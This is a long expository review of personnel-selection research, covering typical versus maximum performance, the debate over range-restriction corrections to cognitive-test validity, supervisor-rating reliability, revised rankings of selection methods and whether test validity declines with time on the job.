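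Marcus and colleagues (2007) studied candidates for managerial posts. They measured maximum performance in an assessment centre, where candidates work through exercises while assessors watch, and used supervisors' ratings for typical performance. As expected, cognitive ability correlated more with maximum performance than with typical performance, while personality traits mostly correlated more with typical performance. Sample sizes ranged from 84 to 873, depending on the comparison.

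That choice of measures makes the result hard to interpret. As Klehe and Latham point out, Marcus and colleagues took the two measures at different times. An assessment centre is also a different situation from a manager's job, and its exercises may have more in common with a cognitive test than the job does. And if supervisors' ratings follow maximum performance, as they did for cashiers, the study didn't have a pure measure of typical performance. That bias would make the two criteria more alike, though, so the real difference could be larger than the one Marcus and colleagues found.

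Researchers on the US Army's Project A divided soldiers' performance into parts. McHenry and colleagues reported in 1990 that cognitive tests predicted technical proficiency far better than they predicted effort or personal discipline. Technical proficiency is roughly what a soldier can do when asked to demonstrate it, while effort and discipline have more to do with what the soldier does day to day.

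The contrast partly reflects how each outcome was measured. A proficiency test has more in common with a cognitive test than a superior's opinion of someone's discipline does. Written tests of proficiency and job knowledge also favour people who are good at written tests. Hands-on tests avoid much of this problem, but the National Research Council notes that they may cover only a small or unusual part of a job. Even so, Project A makes it hard to give cognitive tests a single validity for predicting "job performance", since a test can be a good predictor of whether a soldier knows how to repair a radio but a poor predictor of whether the soldier turns up on time.

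Personality questionnaires don't always fill that gap. Xu observed 48 sushi chefs in Canada at their usual pace and at their best, and expected the difference between the two to vary with conscientiousness and emotional stability. Neither trait had a significant effect, but self-regulation, a tendency towards negative moods and time in the job did. With only 48 people, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect of personality.

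### Whether effort explains the gap

Most of this research assumes that typical and maximum performance differ because of effort. For this to be true, people must try harder on average when they are observed, and their levels of effort must also become more similar.

Klehe and Anderson confirmed that average effort rises under observation, but the students' effort didn't become more uniform. The standard deviation of time on task was 24 percentage points in the first unobserved period, 24 under observation and 21 afterwards. Clicks per minute varied slightly more under observation than at other times. Since time on task can't exceed 100 percent, an average of 82 percent with such a wide spread means that some students were off task for much of the five minutes, even with the experimenter in the room.

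The correlations in the table don't show how much output varied in each period. Multiplying a correlation by the standard deviation of output gives the extra output associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. The standard deviation of output was 0.33 correct prices per minute in the first period, 0.51 under observation and 0.37 afterwards. For time on task, the extra output was 0.19, 0.21 and 0.20 correct prices per minute. By this measure, time on task went with just as much extra output when someone was watching. Its correlation with output was lower under observation only because output varied more for other reasons. For clicking speed, the extra output did fall under observation, from 0.14 to 0.11, and was 0.16 afterwards.

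For the knowledge test, the same calculation gives 0.11, 0.26 and 0.09. Students who knew more had a much bigger advantage during the five minutes of observation than before or after. Random noise in such a short period could widen the spread of output, but it wouldn't systematically increase the advantage of students who knew more.

So the theory's prediction held in this experiment, but apparently not for the reason the theory gives. Observation made differences in knowledge matter more, while the differences in effort remained.

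Perhaps effort multiplies the effect of ability. Knowing how a catalogue is organised doesn't help a student who is playing a game, and helps most when a student is searching as fast as possible. Or perhaps being observed helps people who are confident in a task and unsettles those who aren't, which would widen the gap between them even if they all tried equally hard. Klehe and Anderson discuss this second possibility, which psychologists call social facilitation and inhibition, but their experiment can't separate it from the first.

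They also tested more directly whether changes in effort explained changes in output. After accounting for each student's performance under observation, they looked at what else helped to predict output when the student was alone. In the first unobserved period, only the measures of effort helped. In the later one, time on task still helped, and so did the efficiency of the student's search. By then, some students had found better ways of working. Typical performance over a longer period includes this kind of learning, which a five-minute test would not measure even if everyone tried their hardest.

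Effort still mattered under observation. Time on task was one of the best predictors of output in all three periods, and the researchers rejected their hypothesis that only knowledge and skill would matter in the observed period. Kirk and Brown had earlier found that confidence and the need for achievement were related to scores on a test of maximum performance. It may be very difficult to create conditions in which a score reflects ability alone.

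The idea that effort multiplies ability is much older than the research on typical and maximum performance, and many textbooks teach it as settled. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested it in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*. They obtained raw data or new analyses from the researchers behind earlier studies, and assembled between 40 and 55 samples with 8,507 to 11,283 people. They compared a model in which the effects of ability and motivation add up with one in which the effect of each depends on the other.

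The separate effects of ability and motivation, added together, accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in job performance that the full model could explain, and their interaction accounted for about 9 percent. If ability and motivation multiplied, ability would matter more for more motivated people, but the interactions that did appear didn't consistently follow this pattern.

The 9 percent is less damaging to that theory than it looks. In the example of Anna and Ben, the two supermarket cashiers, output is speed multiplied by effort, so it is a pure case of multiplication. Suppose that speed and effort are unrelated across a large group of cashiers, and that each has a standard deviation equal to 30 percent of its average. Then 96 percent of the variance in output could come from adding the two effects, and only about 4 percent from the interaction:

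0.3² × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.3²) = 0.0081 / 0.1881 = 0.043

When neither ability nor effort is close to zero, their product behaves much like a sum, so the interaction should be small even if effort does multiply ability. The inconsistent direction of the interactions is a better argument against multiplication, because a product would mean that ability always improves performance more among people who try harder.

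The theory of typical and maximum performance doesn't require effort and ability to multiply. If they add instead, ability still explains a larger share of the differences in people's performance whenever people differ less in effort. But the students didn't differ less in effort under observation, so this version doesn't fit the experiment either. It might fit a real workplace, where a supervisor's opinion can affect someone's career and a supervisor's visit probably motivates people more than an experimenter's.

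The meta-analysis does support the importance of effort in ordinary work. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that ability mattered more than motivation for performance in training and on work-related laboratory tasks, while the two were about equally important on the job. The theory predicts this difference, because training courses and laboratory sessions are usually shorter than jobs and people in them know they are being assessed. But courses and laboratory sessions also involve more new material, which favours people who learn fast and could produce the same result.

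Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that performance depended more on motivation as a temporary state, such as the attention someone is giving to a particular task, than on motivation as a lasting trait. This is a practical problem for employers, who can test an applicant's ability before hiring but can't yet observe how much attention that applicant will give to a dull task on the job.

Asking people about their choices may get closer to typical performance. In an earlier analysis of 79 of the business students, Klehe and Latham compared two kinds of structured interview, one about how applicants behaved in past situations and one about what they would do in future ones. Both took far less time than the term's work they predicted, and both predicted typical teamwork significantly better than maximum teamwork. A short assessment can therefore predict typical performance better than maximum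 performance if it asks people what they have done or intend to do, instead of asking for their best.

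## How strongly cognitive tests predict job performance after statistical correction

The observed correlations behind Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of .51 and the revised estimate of .31 were much closer together than the estimates themselves. In the studies behind the .51 figure, test scores correlated at about .28 with supervisors' ratings. Correcting for errors in the ratings raised the correlation to .36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. Without the correction for range restriction, the gap between the two estimates would be three-quarters smaller.

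The correction for range restriction depends on U, the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by the standard deviation of employees' scores. If r is the correlation among employees, the estimated correlation among applicants is

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The formula assumes that hiring people with high scores doesn't change how much performance rises with each extra point on the test, or how much performance varies among people with the same score. If we measure test scores and performance in employees' standard deviations, performance rises by r for each unit of test score, and the variance in performance unrelated to the test is 1 − r². Applicants' test scores have a standard deviation of U, so the test accounts for r²U² of the variance in their performance. Adding the unrelated variance gives a total of 1 + r²(U² − 1), the expression under the square root. The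 correlation among applicants is rU, the standard deviation of the part the test accounts for, divided by the square root of that total.

Suppose the observed correlation is .25 and the ratings have a reliability of .60. Correcting for errors in the ratings raises the correlation to .32. The range restriction formula then raises it to .46 if U is 1.5, but only to .35 if U is 1.1. Under the utility formula, an employer who believed U was 1.5 would expect nearly a third more benefit from testing than one who believed it was 1.1.

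Both sides accept the formula. They disagree mainly about U.

### Why most studies may need little correction

When an employer hires the top half of its applicants on a test, the standard deviation of the employees' scores is only 60 percent of the applicants', so U is 1.67. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this rarely happened in the studies behind the famous estimates. Most of those studies were concurrent, so the employer had usually hired the workers in some other way, perhaps by interview, before researchers tested them.

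Hiring by interview still narrows the range of test scores, because people who interview well tend to score somewhat higher on cognitive tests. Let c be the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used to choose people. Let v be the variance in that hiring measure among the people hired, as a share of its variance among applicants. Relative to applicants, the employees' standard deviation on the test is

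√(1 − c²(1 − v))

If the employer hires the top half of applicants, v is .36. Schmidt and Hunter gave a correlation of .38 between unstructured interviews and cognitive ability. If c is .38, the spread among employees is 95 percent of the spread among applicants, and U is only 1.05. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection method were around .50, which would make U about 1.09.

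The table applies the correction to the example above, in which the correlation is .32 before any correction for range restriction.

| How the employees came to differ from the applicants | U | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | .32 |
| Top half hired on a measure that correlates .38 with the test | 1.05 | .34 |
| Top half hired on a measure that correlates .50 with the test | 1.09 | .35 |
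| Top tenth hired on an equal mix of the test and an unrelated measure | 1.31 | .41 |
| Hunter's estimate of the restriction | 1.50 | .46 |
| Top half hired on the test alone | 1.67 | .49 |

Researchers who pooled studies could usually calculate U only from predictive studies, because only those had applicants' scores. They then applied it to all the studies. For example, a European meta-analysis from 2003 covered 120 studies and had values of U for 20 of them, with an average of 1.61. The meta-analysis corrected every study by that amount, although 78 percent of them had tested current employees. Together with the correction for errors in ratings, this raised the average validity from .29 to .62.

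In just over half of the 20 or so studies, researchers had inferred U from the proportion of applicants hired instead of measuring it. This assumes that the employer chose people on the test alone. Sackett had earlier checked this assumption against admissions data from 174 American colleges. The colleges offered places to 62 percent of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for the SAT, a university admissions test. The actual average was 1.2.

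Hunter's estimate of .51 has a different problem. The Employment Service's GATB studies he analysed had no scores for applicants, so he pooled employees from many jobs and used their combined spread instead. The average spread within a job was .67 of the combined spread, which makes U 1.5. By the formula above, an employer who hired the top half of applicants must then have chosen them on something that correlated .93 with the GATB. Sackett and colleagues don't believe that nearly every firm in the programme had hired its workers on a very similar test. They also point to newer GATB studies, run in much the same way, in which U was only 1.06.

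They therefore left out the correction for range restriction and averaged four sets of results, weighted by sample size. The older and newer GATB studies had validities of .32 and .27 after correction for errors in ratings. The European studies had a validity of .40, and a smaller British set had .28. The weighted average was .31.

Leaving out the correction treats U as 1, which is probably a little too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this because they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate when nobody knows how the employees were hired. The most severe restriction they consider plausible for an average study would come from an employer hiring the top 5 percent on a measure that correlates .50 with the test. Correcting for that would raise .31 to only about .35. They admit that they had used the old corrections themselves and taught them to their students, and SIOP reports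 that Sackett called the new article a "course correction" for his field.

### The replies

Critics object that the range of employees' scores can be restricted in ways that have little to do with how the firm hired them. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A Response to Speculations About Concurrent Validities in Selection*, list several. Firms dismiss people who do badly in probation and promote people who do very well, and the best candidates sometimes take a job elsewhere. Each can remove people from one end of the range. Ones and Viswesvaran add that many employers run concurrent studies to check a test they already use, partly to protect themselves in court. Those firms may well have hired their employees on the test.

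*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) also describes conditions in which concurrent studies need a substantial correction. A simple case is an employer who switches suppliers and tries the new cognitive test on people hired with the old one. The two tests measure nearly the same thing, so c is high and the employees' scores vary much less than applicants' scores would.

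In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to Oh and colleagues, Sackett and his co-authors support correcting for range restriction wherever researchers have the necessary data. They agree that range restriction can be large in the settings Oh and colleagues describe, but think such settings are uncommon among the studies in the meta-analyses. They say elsewhere that range restriction has a large effect only if the employer hired no more than about a tenth of its applicants and chose them using a measure that correlates more than .70 with the test.

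Ones and Viswesvaran's best argument is that the GATB manual gives the standard deviation of scores in every sample, so researchers don't need to guess how much the range of employees' scores was restricted. Hunter used those figures, and Sackett and colleagues rejected his result as implausible without reanalysing them. If employees' scores really varied as little as the figures indicate, it shouldn't matter whether anyone can explain why.

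But U is a ratio of two spreads, and the manual gives only the employees' spread. Hunter took the other from workers in many different jobs. If the spread within an average job was .67 of the spread across all of them, differences within jobs accounted for about 45 percent of the total variance (.67 squared) and differences between jobs for the other 55 percent. Few people with low scores apply for accounting jobs or become accountants, so both accountants and an accounting firm's applicants would score closer together than the whole workforce. The firm needs to know how well the test distinguishes among those applicants.

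The same point limits the argument in *It Takes More Than Meta-Analysis to Kill Cognitive Ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) that people end up in jobs that match their cognitive ability even if no employer ever tests them, because education and interviews both depend on it. This sorting very likely happens, but it increases U only if it happens between application and the study. If most of it happens before people apply, it narrows the applicants' scores as well as the employees', and U stays close to 1.

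Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of General Mental Ability's Demise Are the Next Red Herring*, doubt that much sorting took place before people applied. They found that most jobs in the GATB studies were entry-level and that only 4 percent of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree. People are also poor judges of their own cognitive ability, so they are unlikely to choose jobs by it. If little sorting took place, the applicants may have resembled the general workforce, and Hunter's comparison would be reasonable. But that would make it harder to explain why the employees' scores were so close together. Cucina and Hayes acknowledge that nobody has a solid explanation for the .67 figure.

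Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that the standard deviation of scores is about 10 percent smaller among applicants for a particular job than in the whole workforce. Adjusting Hunter's correction for this difference is a compromise that would reduce U from 1.5 to 1.35, and the corrected validity in the example from .46 to .42. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that even with this adjustment, the correction would be more accurate than none.

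The critics also argue that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities. Cucina and Hayes cite averages of .23 and .21 from a large 1980 meta-analysis. If restriction had been much worse in the predictive studies, their correlations should have been lower, unless something else offset this, such as applicants taking the test more seriously than employees do. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of study are about equally restricted, but not that either is restricted very much. The averages would also be similar if U were close to 1 in both, as it could be if employers in the predictive studies never saw the scores, which was the case in the GATB programme.

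Some researchers think that even .51 is too low. In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (2006), Hunter, Schmidt and Le estimated that earlier meta-analyses had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent. They argued that when employers hire on something other than the test, they select people partly for ability but not for the random error in their test scores. The spread of real ability therefore shrinks more than the spread of test scores, which still includes all of that error. Suppose the test has a reliability of .80 among applicants. If the spread of employees' scores is .67 of the applicants' spread, the spread of their real ability is only about .56 of the applicants', and U for ability is 1.8.

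The reasoning is sound, so the table slightly understates the corrected validity where the employer hired on something other than the test. But the difference is large only when the original U is large. If the spread in test scores among employees is 95 percent of the spread among applicants, the spread in ability is about 94 percent, and the correction hardly changes. Hunter and colleagues can therefore restore the estimate of .51 only if Hunter's U was roughly right.

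Part of the gap comes from comparing different sets of jobs, not from U. Kulikowski and others point out that .31 covers all jobs while .51 covers only those of medium complexity, so Hunter's .45 for all jobs is a better starting point for measuring the size of the revision.

### What data would decide the size of the correction

The disagreement about U is mostly about facts, namely how employers chose the people whom researchers later tested, how many applicants they turned away, and how varied the applicants' abilities were. Old studies seldom recorded these facts, but new ones could. *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems in Light of New Findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a firm running a concurrent study should give the same test to its current applicants and leave the scores out of its hiring decisions. The firm could then calculate U directly from the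 standard deviations of employees' and applicants' scores. We would learn far more from a few dozen such studies in different kinds of job than from further argument about which settings are plausible.

Researchers could also investigate why U was 1.5 in the older GATB studies and 1.06 in the newer ones by comparing employees' standard deviations for the same or similar jobs in both sets. If the spread among employees is the same, the difference must come from the group Hunter used for comparison.

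When U is unknown, choosing which estimate to publish takes judgment. Sackett and colleagues would leave out the correction and warn that the result is probably a slight underestimate. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that a deliberately conservative estimate is biased, and that research should aim for accuracy. They are right about the principle, but a correction that takes U from the wrong studies is also inaccurate. For a typical concurrent study, the most reasonable guess seems to be a U of around 1.1. This modest correction would give a validity of about .34 for the older data.

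*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (2024) provides new data on which comparison group to use. Steel and Fariborzi analysed scores from four periods on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute cognitive test, and found that the scores of applicants for the same occupation had become more alike. They attribute this to rising education. An employer that accepts applications only from graduates has excluded many people with lower test scores before it tests anyone. An old national norm then exaggerates how much the applicants' scores vary, and correcting with it exaggerates the test's validity.

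They also examined 649 validity coefficients from the GATB and the Wonderlic, and found that range restriction corrections are now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. This supports Sackett and colleagues' view of present-day applicants, but it doesn't show that Hunter's correction was wrong for the 1950s, when applicants may have been more varied. In the most extreme comparison, test scores explained 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in the historical data, after correction, and 2.6 percent in contemporary data. Taking square roots gives correlations of about .65 and .16.

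### Studies from this century

Most of the studies behind both the .51 and .31 estimates are decades old, so Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) limited their meta-analysis to studies from 2000 onwards. They found 153 samples totalling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16, and the real differences between settings had a standard deviation of .09. If those differences are normally distributed, the observed correlation would lie between about .04 and .28 in four workplaces out of five. They corrected for errors in the performance measures, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only, which raised the average to .22.

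Ones and Viswesvaran had seen an early version of this analysis and objected that it didn't correct the concurrent studies. But even applying Hunter's U of 1.5 and a reliability of .60 to every study would raise .16 only to .30, so disagreement about U can't explain the gap between the new studies and the old estimate of .51.

Sackett's group suggested that jobs have changed. Manufacturing dominated the older data, and supervisors rated machine operators mostly on the quantity and quality of their output. More people now work in teams, and supervisors' ratings may cover helpfulness and cooperation, which depend less on cognitive ability. Ones and Viswesvaran find this unconvincing because modern work also involves more information and more to learn, which should make ability more important. They also note that Schmidt and Hunter's figure of .51 did not include the simplest manufacturing jobs.

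Both changes could have happened at once. To separate them, researchers could compare old and new studies that cover similar jobs and use similar rating forms. If the correlation has fallen even where the jobs have stayed the same, changes in teamwork and manufacturing are poor explanations for the fall.

Steel and Fariborzi attribute the low correlations to employers already selecting for ability when they ask for a degree, which leaves less for a test to predict. They regard degrees as a very inefficient way of measuring ability. If they are right, tests do predict less when an employer is choosing among graduates, but that doesn't mean ability matters less for doing the work. However, the filtering would have to be strong. By the range restriction formula, the observed correlation would drop from .25 to .16 only if the spread of employees' scores shrank by more than a third.

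The published studies may also be unrepresentative. By 2000, most psychologists agreed that cognitive tests predicted job performance, so a study confirming it had little new to report. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the studies published since then favour contrary findings, or new tests meant to improve on cognitive ability, though they raised this only as a question and gave no evidence. One way to check is to compare studies designed to test cognitive ability with studies that included it only as a control.

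The decline had also begun before 2000. Observed validity in the GATB programme averaged .25 in the older studies and .21 in the newer ones, which followed the same template. Selective publication since 2000 can't explain that earlier fall. The evidence is fairly strong that cognitive tests now predict rated performance less well than in the old studies, but the cause is uncertain.

### Whether supervisors' ratings are a fair criterion

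All of these estimates depend heavily on supervisors' ratings. In *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015), Richardson and Norgate question both the ratings and the corrections. Hundreds of studies before the 1970s had found correlations of roughly .2 to .3, and the corrections raised them to about .5. Richardson and Norgate doubt that supervisors' subjective opinions measure performance well enough to support an estimate that high.

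One widely used meta-analysis put the reliability of supervisors' ratings, measured as the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee, at .52. Many researchers assume .60, and the National Research Council committee that reviewed the GATB preferred .80. A recent estimate for managers is .46. An observed validity of .25 becomes .28 when corrected with a reliability of .80, .32 with .60, .35 with .52 and .37 with .46. A lower reliability produces a higher corrected validity, and the choice of reliability can change the result by nearly as much as a moderate correction for range restriction.

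The correction treats all disagreement between supervisors as random error. But two supervisors may disagree because one sees how an employee handles customers and the other sees the paperwork. Averaging their ratings would then give a broader measure of the job, and the correction wouldn't necessarily estimate how well the test predicts that measure. Sackett and colleagues consider support for the correction close to a consensus in their field, but acknowledge that a minority of psychologists oppose it. Schoen goes further in *Hocus-Pocus and Hydraulics Functions* (2023), calling the use of any corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

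A prejudice that supervisors share would be a worse problem than disagreement among them, because correcting for random error would not remove it. If supervisors tend to overrate people who speak confidently and have been to university, and those people also do well on tests, the ratings will correlate with test scores for reasons unrelated to the work. The ratings would also look reliable, because the supervisors would agree with each other.

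One reply is that cognitive tests also predict outcomes that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. Salgado and Moscoso analysed 630 samples from the GATB programme and found that general mental ability predicted ratings, production records and work sample results, though not all three equally strongly. Hunter had found that ability predicts work samples better than it predicts ratings. If prejudice accounted for most of the correlation with ratings, ability should predict objective measures less well than it predicts ratings.

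This is a good answer to the claim that the relationship is an illusion, but a weaker one to the claim that ratings are a poor measure of ordinary work. Work samples measure people at their best, and supervisors may mostly see people at their best too. Production records come closer to typical performance, but they exist for only some jobs and leave out whatever a firm doesn't count.

### The revised ranking of selection methods

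Cognitive tests no longer ranked near the top when Sackett and colleagues recalculated the validity of other methods in the same way. The table compares their estimates with those of Schmidt and Hunter. The last column gives the tenth percentile of estimated validity across settings, so validity should be higher in about nine settings in ten.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Tenth percentile |
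|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata, scored from past data | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Assessment centre | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

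(Biodata are answers to questions about a person's background and past experiences. In this version, researchers score the answers according to which ones went with good performance in earlier groups.)

Some of the changes come from new data. The old figure for work samples came from a 1974 review. The new one comes from 54 studies with an average observed validity of .26, or .33 after correction for errors in the criterion. All but one of those studies were concurrent, and their results hadn't been corrected for range restriction.

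The exact order in the table is less certain than it appears. The validity of work samples is only .02 higher than that of cognitive tests, a smaller difference than choosing another reliability for the ratings would make. The estimate for structured interviews rests on 105 studies with 7,864 people, compared with 884 studies and 88,894 people for cognitive tests. The validity of structured interviews also varies widely, from .18 to .66 in the middle 80 percent of settings. A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which have slightly lower average validity than structured interviews but higher validity in the worst settings.

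Sackett and colleagues note that the early result from this century's studies, .23, would move cognitive tests from fifth to twelfth among selection methods. That comparison is a little unfair, because it uses recent studies for cognitive tests and older ones for most other methods. If supervisors' ratings now reflect different things, or if applicants are more alike than they used to be, the validity of job knowledge tests and work samples may have fallen too.

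The choice of criterion may also favour interviews. An interviewer's score and a supervisor's rating are both one person's judgement of another, and a candidate who makes a good impression may do well on both without being better at the job. Structured interviews reduce this risk but can't remove it.

The revision has a larger practical effect when employers combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best possible prediction from six methods together, including cognitive tests, structured interviews and biodata. Leaving out the cognitive test reduced the combined validity from .66 to .46 with the older estimates, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. Cognitive tests also have the largest average difference between Black and White candidates of the methods compared, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, so an employer who leaves them out can choose a more diverse group with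 little loss in predicted performance.

Sackett and colleagues still see a use for cognitive tests when an employer has many applicants to screen or wants people it can train from scratch.

### Signs and samples

Apart from integrity tests, which rank equally with cognitive tests, the top-ranked methods are specific to a particular job. Sackett and colleagues connect this with Wernimont and Campbell's 1968 distinction between signs and samples. A sign is evidence of a general quality that the job should require, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness. A sample is a piece of the behaviour that the job requires. For an insurance clerk, an arithmetic test provides a sign and processing a claim provides a sample. A structured interview can also collect samples, less directly, by asking candidates how they dealt with a difficult customer.

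A sign predicts performance only if the employer has picked a quality that matters in the job and the test measures it well. A sample needs fewer assumptions. A candidate who processes a claim correctly has used whatever mix of knowledge, care and reasoning the task requires, so the employer doesn't need to know the proportions.

Job knowledge tests provide some of the clearest evidence that tests predict performance better when they match the job. A 1993 meta-analysis found an average observed validity of .22 across 164 studies, some of which used tests with little relevance to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average was .31 in the 59 studies that tested knowledge of the job in question.

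But a work sample is a test of maximum performance. It can match the tasks in a job without matching the conditions in which people usually do them. The supermarket cashiers' timed test, for example, was a work sample but a poor guide to their everyday speed. Sackett and colleagues make the same point about the US Army's hands-on tests, in which a soldier repaired a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers would try their best during a test that short, however hard they worked on an ordinary day.

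Sackett argued in 2007 that an organisation could reasonably select people for maximum performance if its training, leadership and culture keep everyday work close to people's best. A supermarket with attentive managers and constant queues might do well to hire the fastest cashiers on a timed test, while one that leaves its cashiers alone for most of the day has more reason to ask previous employers how applicants usually worked.

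## Whether a test's predictions weaken as time on the job passes

An insurance firm that tests an applicant might want to predict how well she will handle claims in five years, or how much work she will get through over her whole first year. People call both long-term prediction, but time affects them differently. She or the job may have changed in five years, while a full year of work gives her good and bad days a chance to even out.

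### Performance long after the test

When researchers measure the same people's job performance repeatedly, the correlation between two periods tends to shrink as the time between them grows. Psychologists call this a simplex pattern. For example, the clerk who does best in March is usually still near the top in April, but her rank the following March is harder to predict.

Suppose performance in each month correlates .90 with performance in the next, and earlier months affect later ones only through the months in between. The correlations then multiply, so performance correlates .81 across two months and .28 across a year. If people also differ in lasting ways, the correlation will level off instead of falling towards zero.

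In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) pooled 23 sets of repeated performance measurements and found that the correlations declined with time in every set. This doesn't prove that an ability test loses its value, because a test that predicts only the lasting differences between people will predict performance in the fifth year as well as in the first, however much the rest of their performance changes.

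So they also examined 54 sequences in which researchers had used a test to predict performance on at least three later occasions. Some covered an hour's practice at a coordination task and others decades of scientific work. Validity fell in 44 of the 54, by an average of .15 from the first occasion to the last. Several sequences could come from the same people, so the 54 aren't fully independent, but a split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

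A fall of that size would matter to an employer. The firm in the earlier example, which hired the top fifth of its applicants, gained about $8,700 a year per hire at a validity of .31, or about $43,000 over five years. If validity fell evenly from .31 in the first year to .16 in the fifth, the five-year total would be about $33,000.

Hulin and colleagues thought the true decline was steeper. In the few sequences where they could correct for both unreliability and changes in the spread of performance, the correlation fell by a median of .29 and an average of .60. Taking these figures literally would be unwise, because one corrected fall was 1.21, which would make even a perfect correlation negative.

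The correction for unreliability probably made the decline look steeper. Most studies didn't report the reliability of their performance measures, so Hulin and colleagues estimated it from the correlation between neighbouring occasions. If beginners' ranks change quickly because they are learning at different speeds, that correlation will be low at first. The correction then treats real change as error and raises the early validities most. The uncorrected average of .15 is a safer guide. Keil and Cortina reviewed the question again in 2001 and also found that validity tends to decline.

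Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff (1988) reached a more optimistic conclusion by comparing workers with different amounts of experience. The gap in performance between more and less able workers stayed roughly constant over about the first five years on the job. If ability mattered only while people were learning a job, less able workers should eventually catch up.

However, that comparison used different people at each level of experience. If the weakest performers leave, the less able workers who remain after five years will perform unusually well for their test scores. The gap would then look smaller than if everyone had stayed, so these departures can't explain why it failed to close. But a constant gap doesn't guarantee a constant validity coefficient. If workers' performance becomes more varied for other reasons, such as motivation, the same gap will account for a smaller share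 of the differences between them. Farrell and McDaniel's 2001 comparison of GATB workers also used different people at each level of experience. Following the same employees for years would be more informative, provided the researchers could account for those who left.

Salgado and Moscoso defend their use of old GATB studies partly by citing the National Research Council committee's finding that validity doesn't decline over time. But observed validity was lower in the newer GATB studies than in the older ones, so the finding makes more sense if it refers to a worker's years in a job. In that case, it isn't evidence that a study from the 1950s applies to workers today.

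### Changing people and changing tasks

A test score might become less useful because the person's abilities have changed since the test, or because the work now depends on different things. An employer needs to know which, because retesting would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

Adults' relative standing on cognitive tests changes slowly. In the meta-analysis *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit (2024) estimated that scores at age 20 correlate .76 with scores five years later. The correlation falls little further over longer intervals, and stability remains high from late adolescence to late adulthood.

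Measurement error causes part of the shortfall from 1. If the test has a reliability of .90 on both occasions, the correlation between people's actual abilities is about .76/.90, or .84. Suppose the test correlates .30 with performance now, and performance always depends on current ability to the same degree. The old scores would correlate about .30 × .84, or .25, with performance five years later. Changes in people's ability could therefore explain a fall of about .05, a third of the average fall that Hulin and colleagues found. They could explain even less of a fall over an hour's practice.

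Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, found a good way to separate the two explanations. They had up to four consecutive years of students' cognitive test scores from high school, followed by four years of their college grades. They could check whether scores become outdated by comparing how well older and newer scores predicted grades from the same college year, and whether the work had changed by comparing how well one set of scores predicted grades in each year of college.

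The age of the scores made only a modest difference. Changes in what determined students' performance had a much stronger effect. This is the best evidence on the question, because most studies test people only once and so can't separate the age of the scores from the experience people have gained since the test. But the evidence comes from college students, who choose their own courses, and a B in one course may be harder to earn than an A in another. Dahlke and colleagues had to consider whether these choices distorted the grades. An employer would have a similar problem with promotions, because a supervisor may judge a new manager more harshly than an experienced clerk.

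Practice can change what a task requires, even when the task itself stays the same. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports how closely tasks correlated with an established intelligence test before and after a long series of daily practice sessions. For simple speed tasks, the correlation with the test's measure of speed fell from .58 to .28. For working memory tasks, which require people to hold and update information, the correlations with reasoning fell from .82–.96 to .50–.68, though the drop was statistically significant only at the slower presentation speeds. For memory of recently learned material, the correlation with the test did not change significantly.

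A plausible reason a test's predictions would weaken over time is that people at first reason through a task and later do it by routine. A new claims clerk has to work out which form a burst pipe requires. After fifty such claims, she knows which form to use, and her speed depends more on her habits and how much she cares about finishing.

*Commenting on the “Great Debate”* reports broad agreement among researchers that validities shift because performance depends on different things as people learn. As an exception, it notes that general ability should remain useful in complex or inconsistent work that people can't turn into a routine. For example, a clerk who handles disputed claims may face new problems every week for twenty years.

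In 1989 the psychologist Kevin Murphy developed this idea into a theory of job stages. In a transition stage, people are new to a job or their main duties have changed, so they have to learn, plan and make unfamiliar decisions, and ability matters most. In a maintenance stage, they mostly do what they already know how to do, and personality and motivation matter more.

Murphy's theory predicts that validity can rise again. If the insurance firm replaces its claims software, clerks in the maintenance stage return to the transition stage, and their old test scores might predict their performance better than they did the month before. A firm that constantly changes its systems might see no decline. Researchers could test this by tracking the correlation between old scores and monthly output before and after a planned software change. Comparing offices that changed on different dates would help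 rule out other causes.

Murphy's theory also helps explain the steady gap that Schmidt and his co-authors reported. Some jobs keep changing more than others, so a test's predictions may weaken sharply in one job and not at all in another. But the theory can explain almost any pattern after the fact unless someone specifies beforehand which periods count as transitions.

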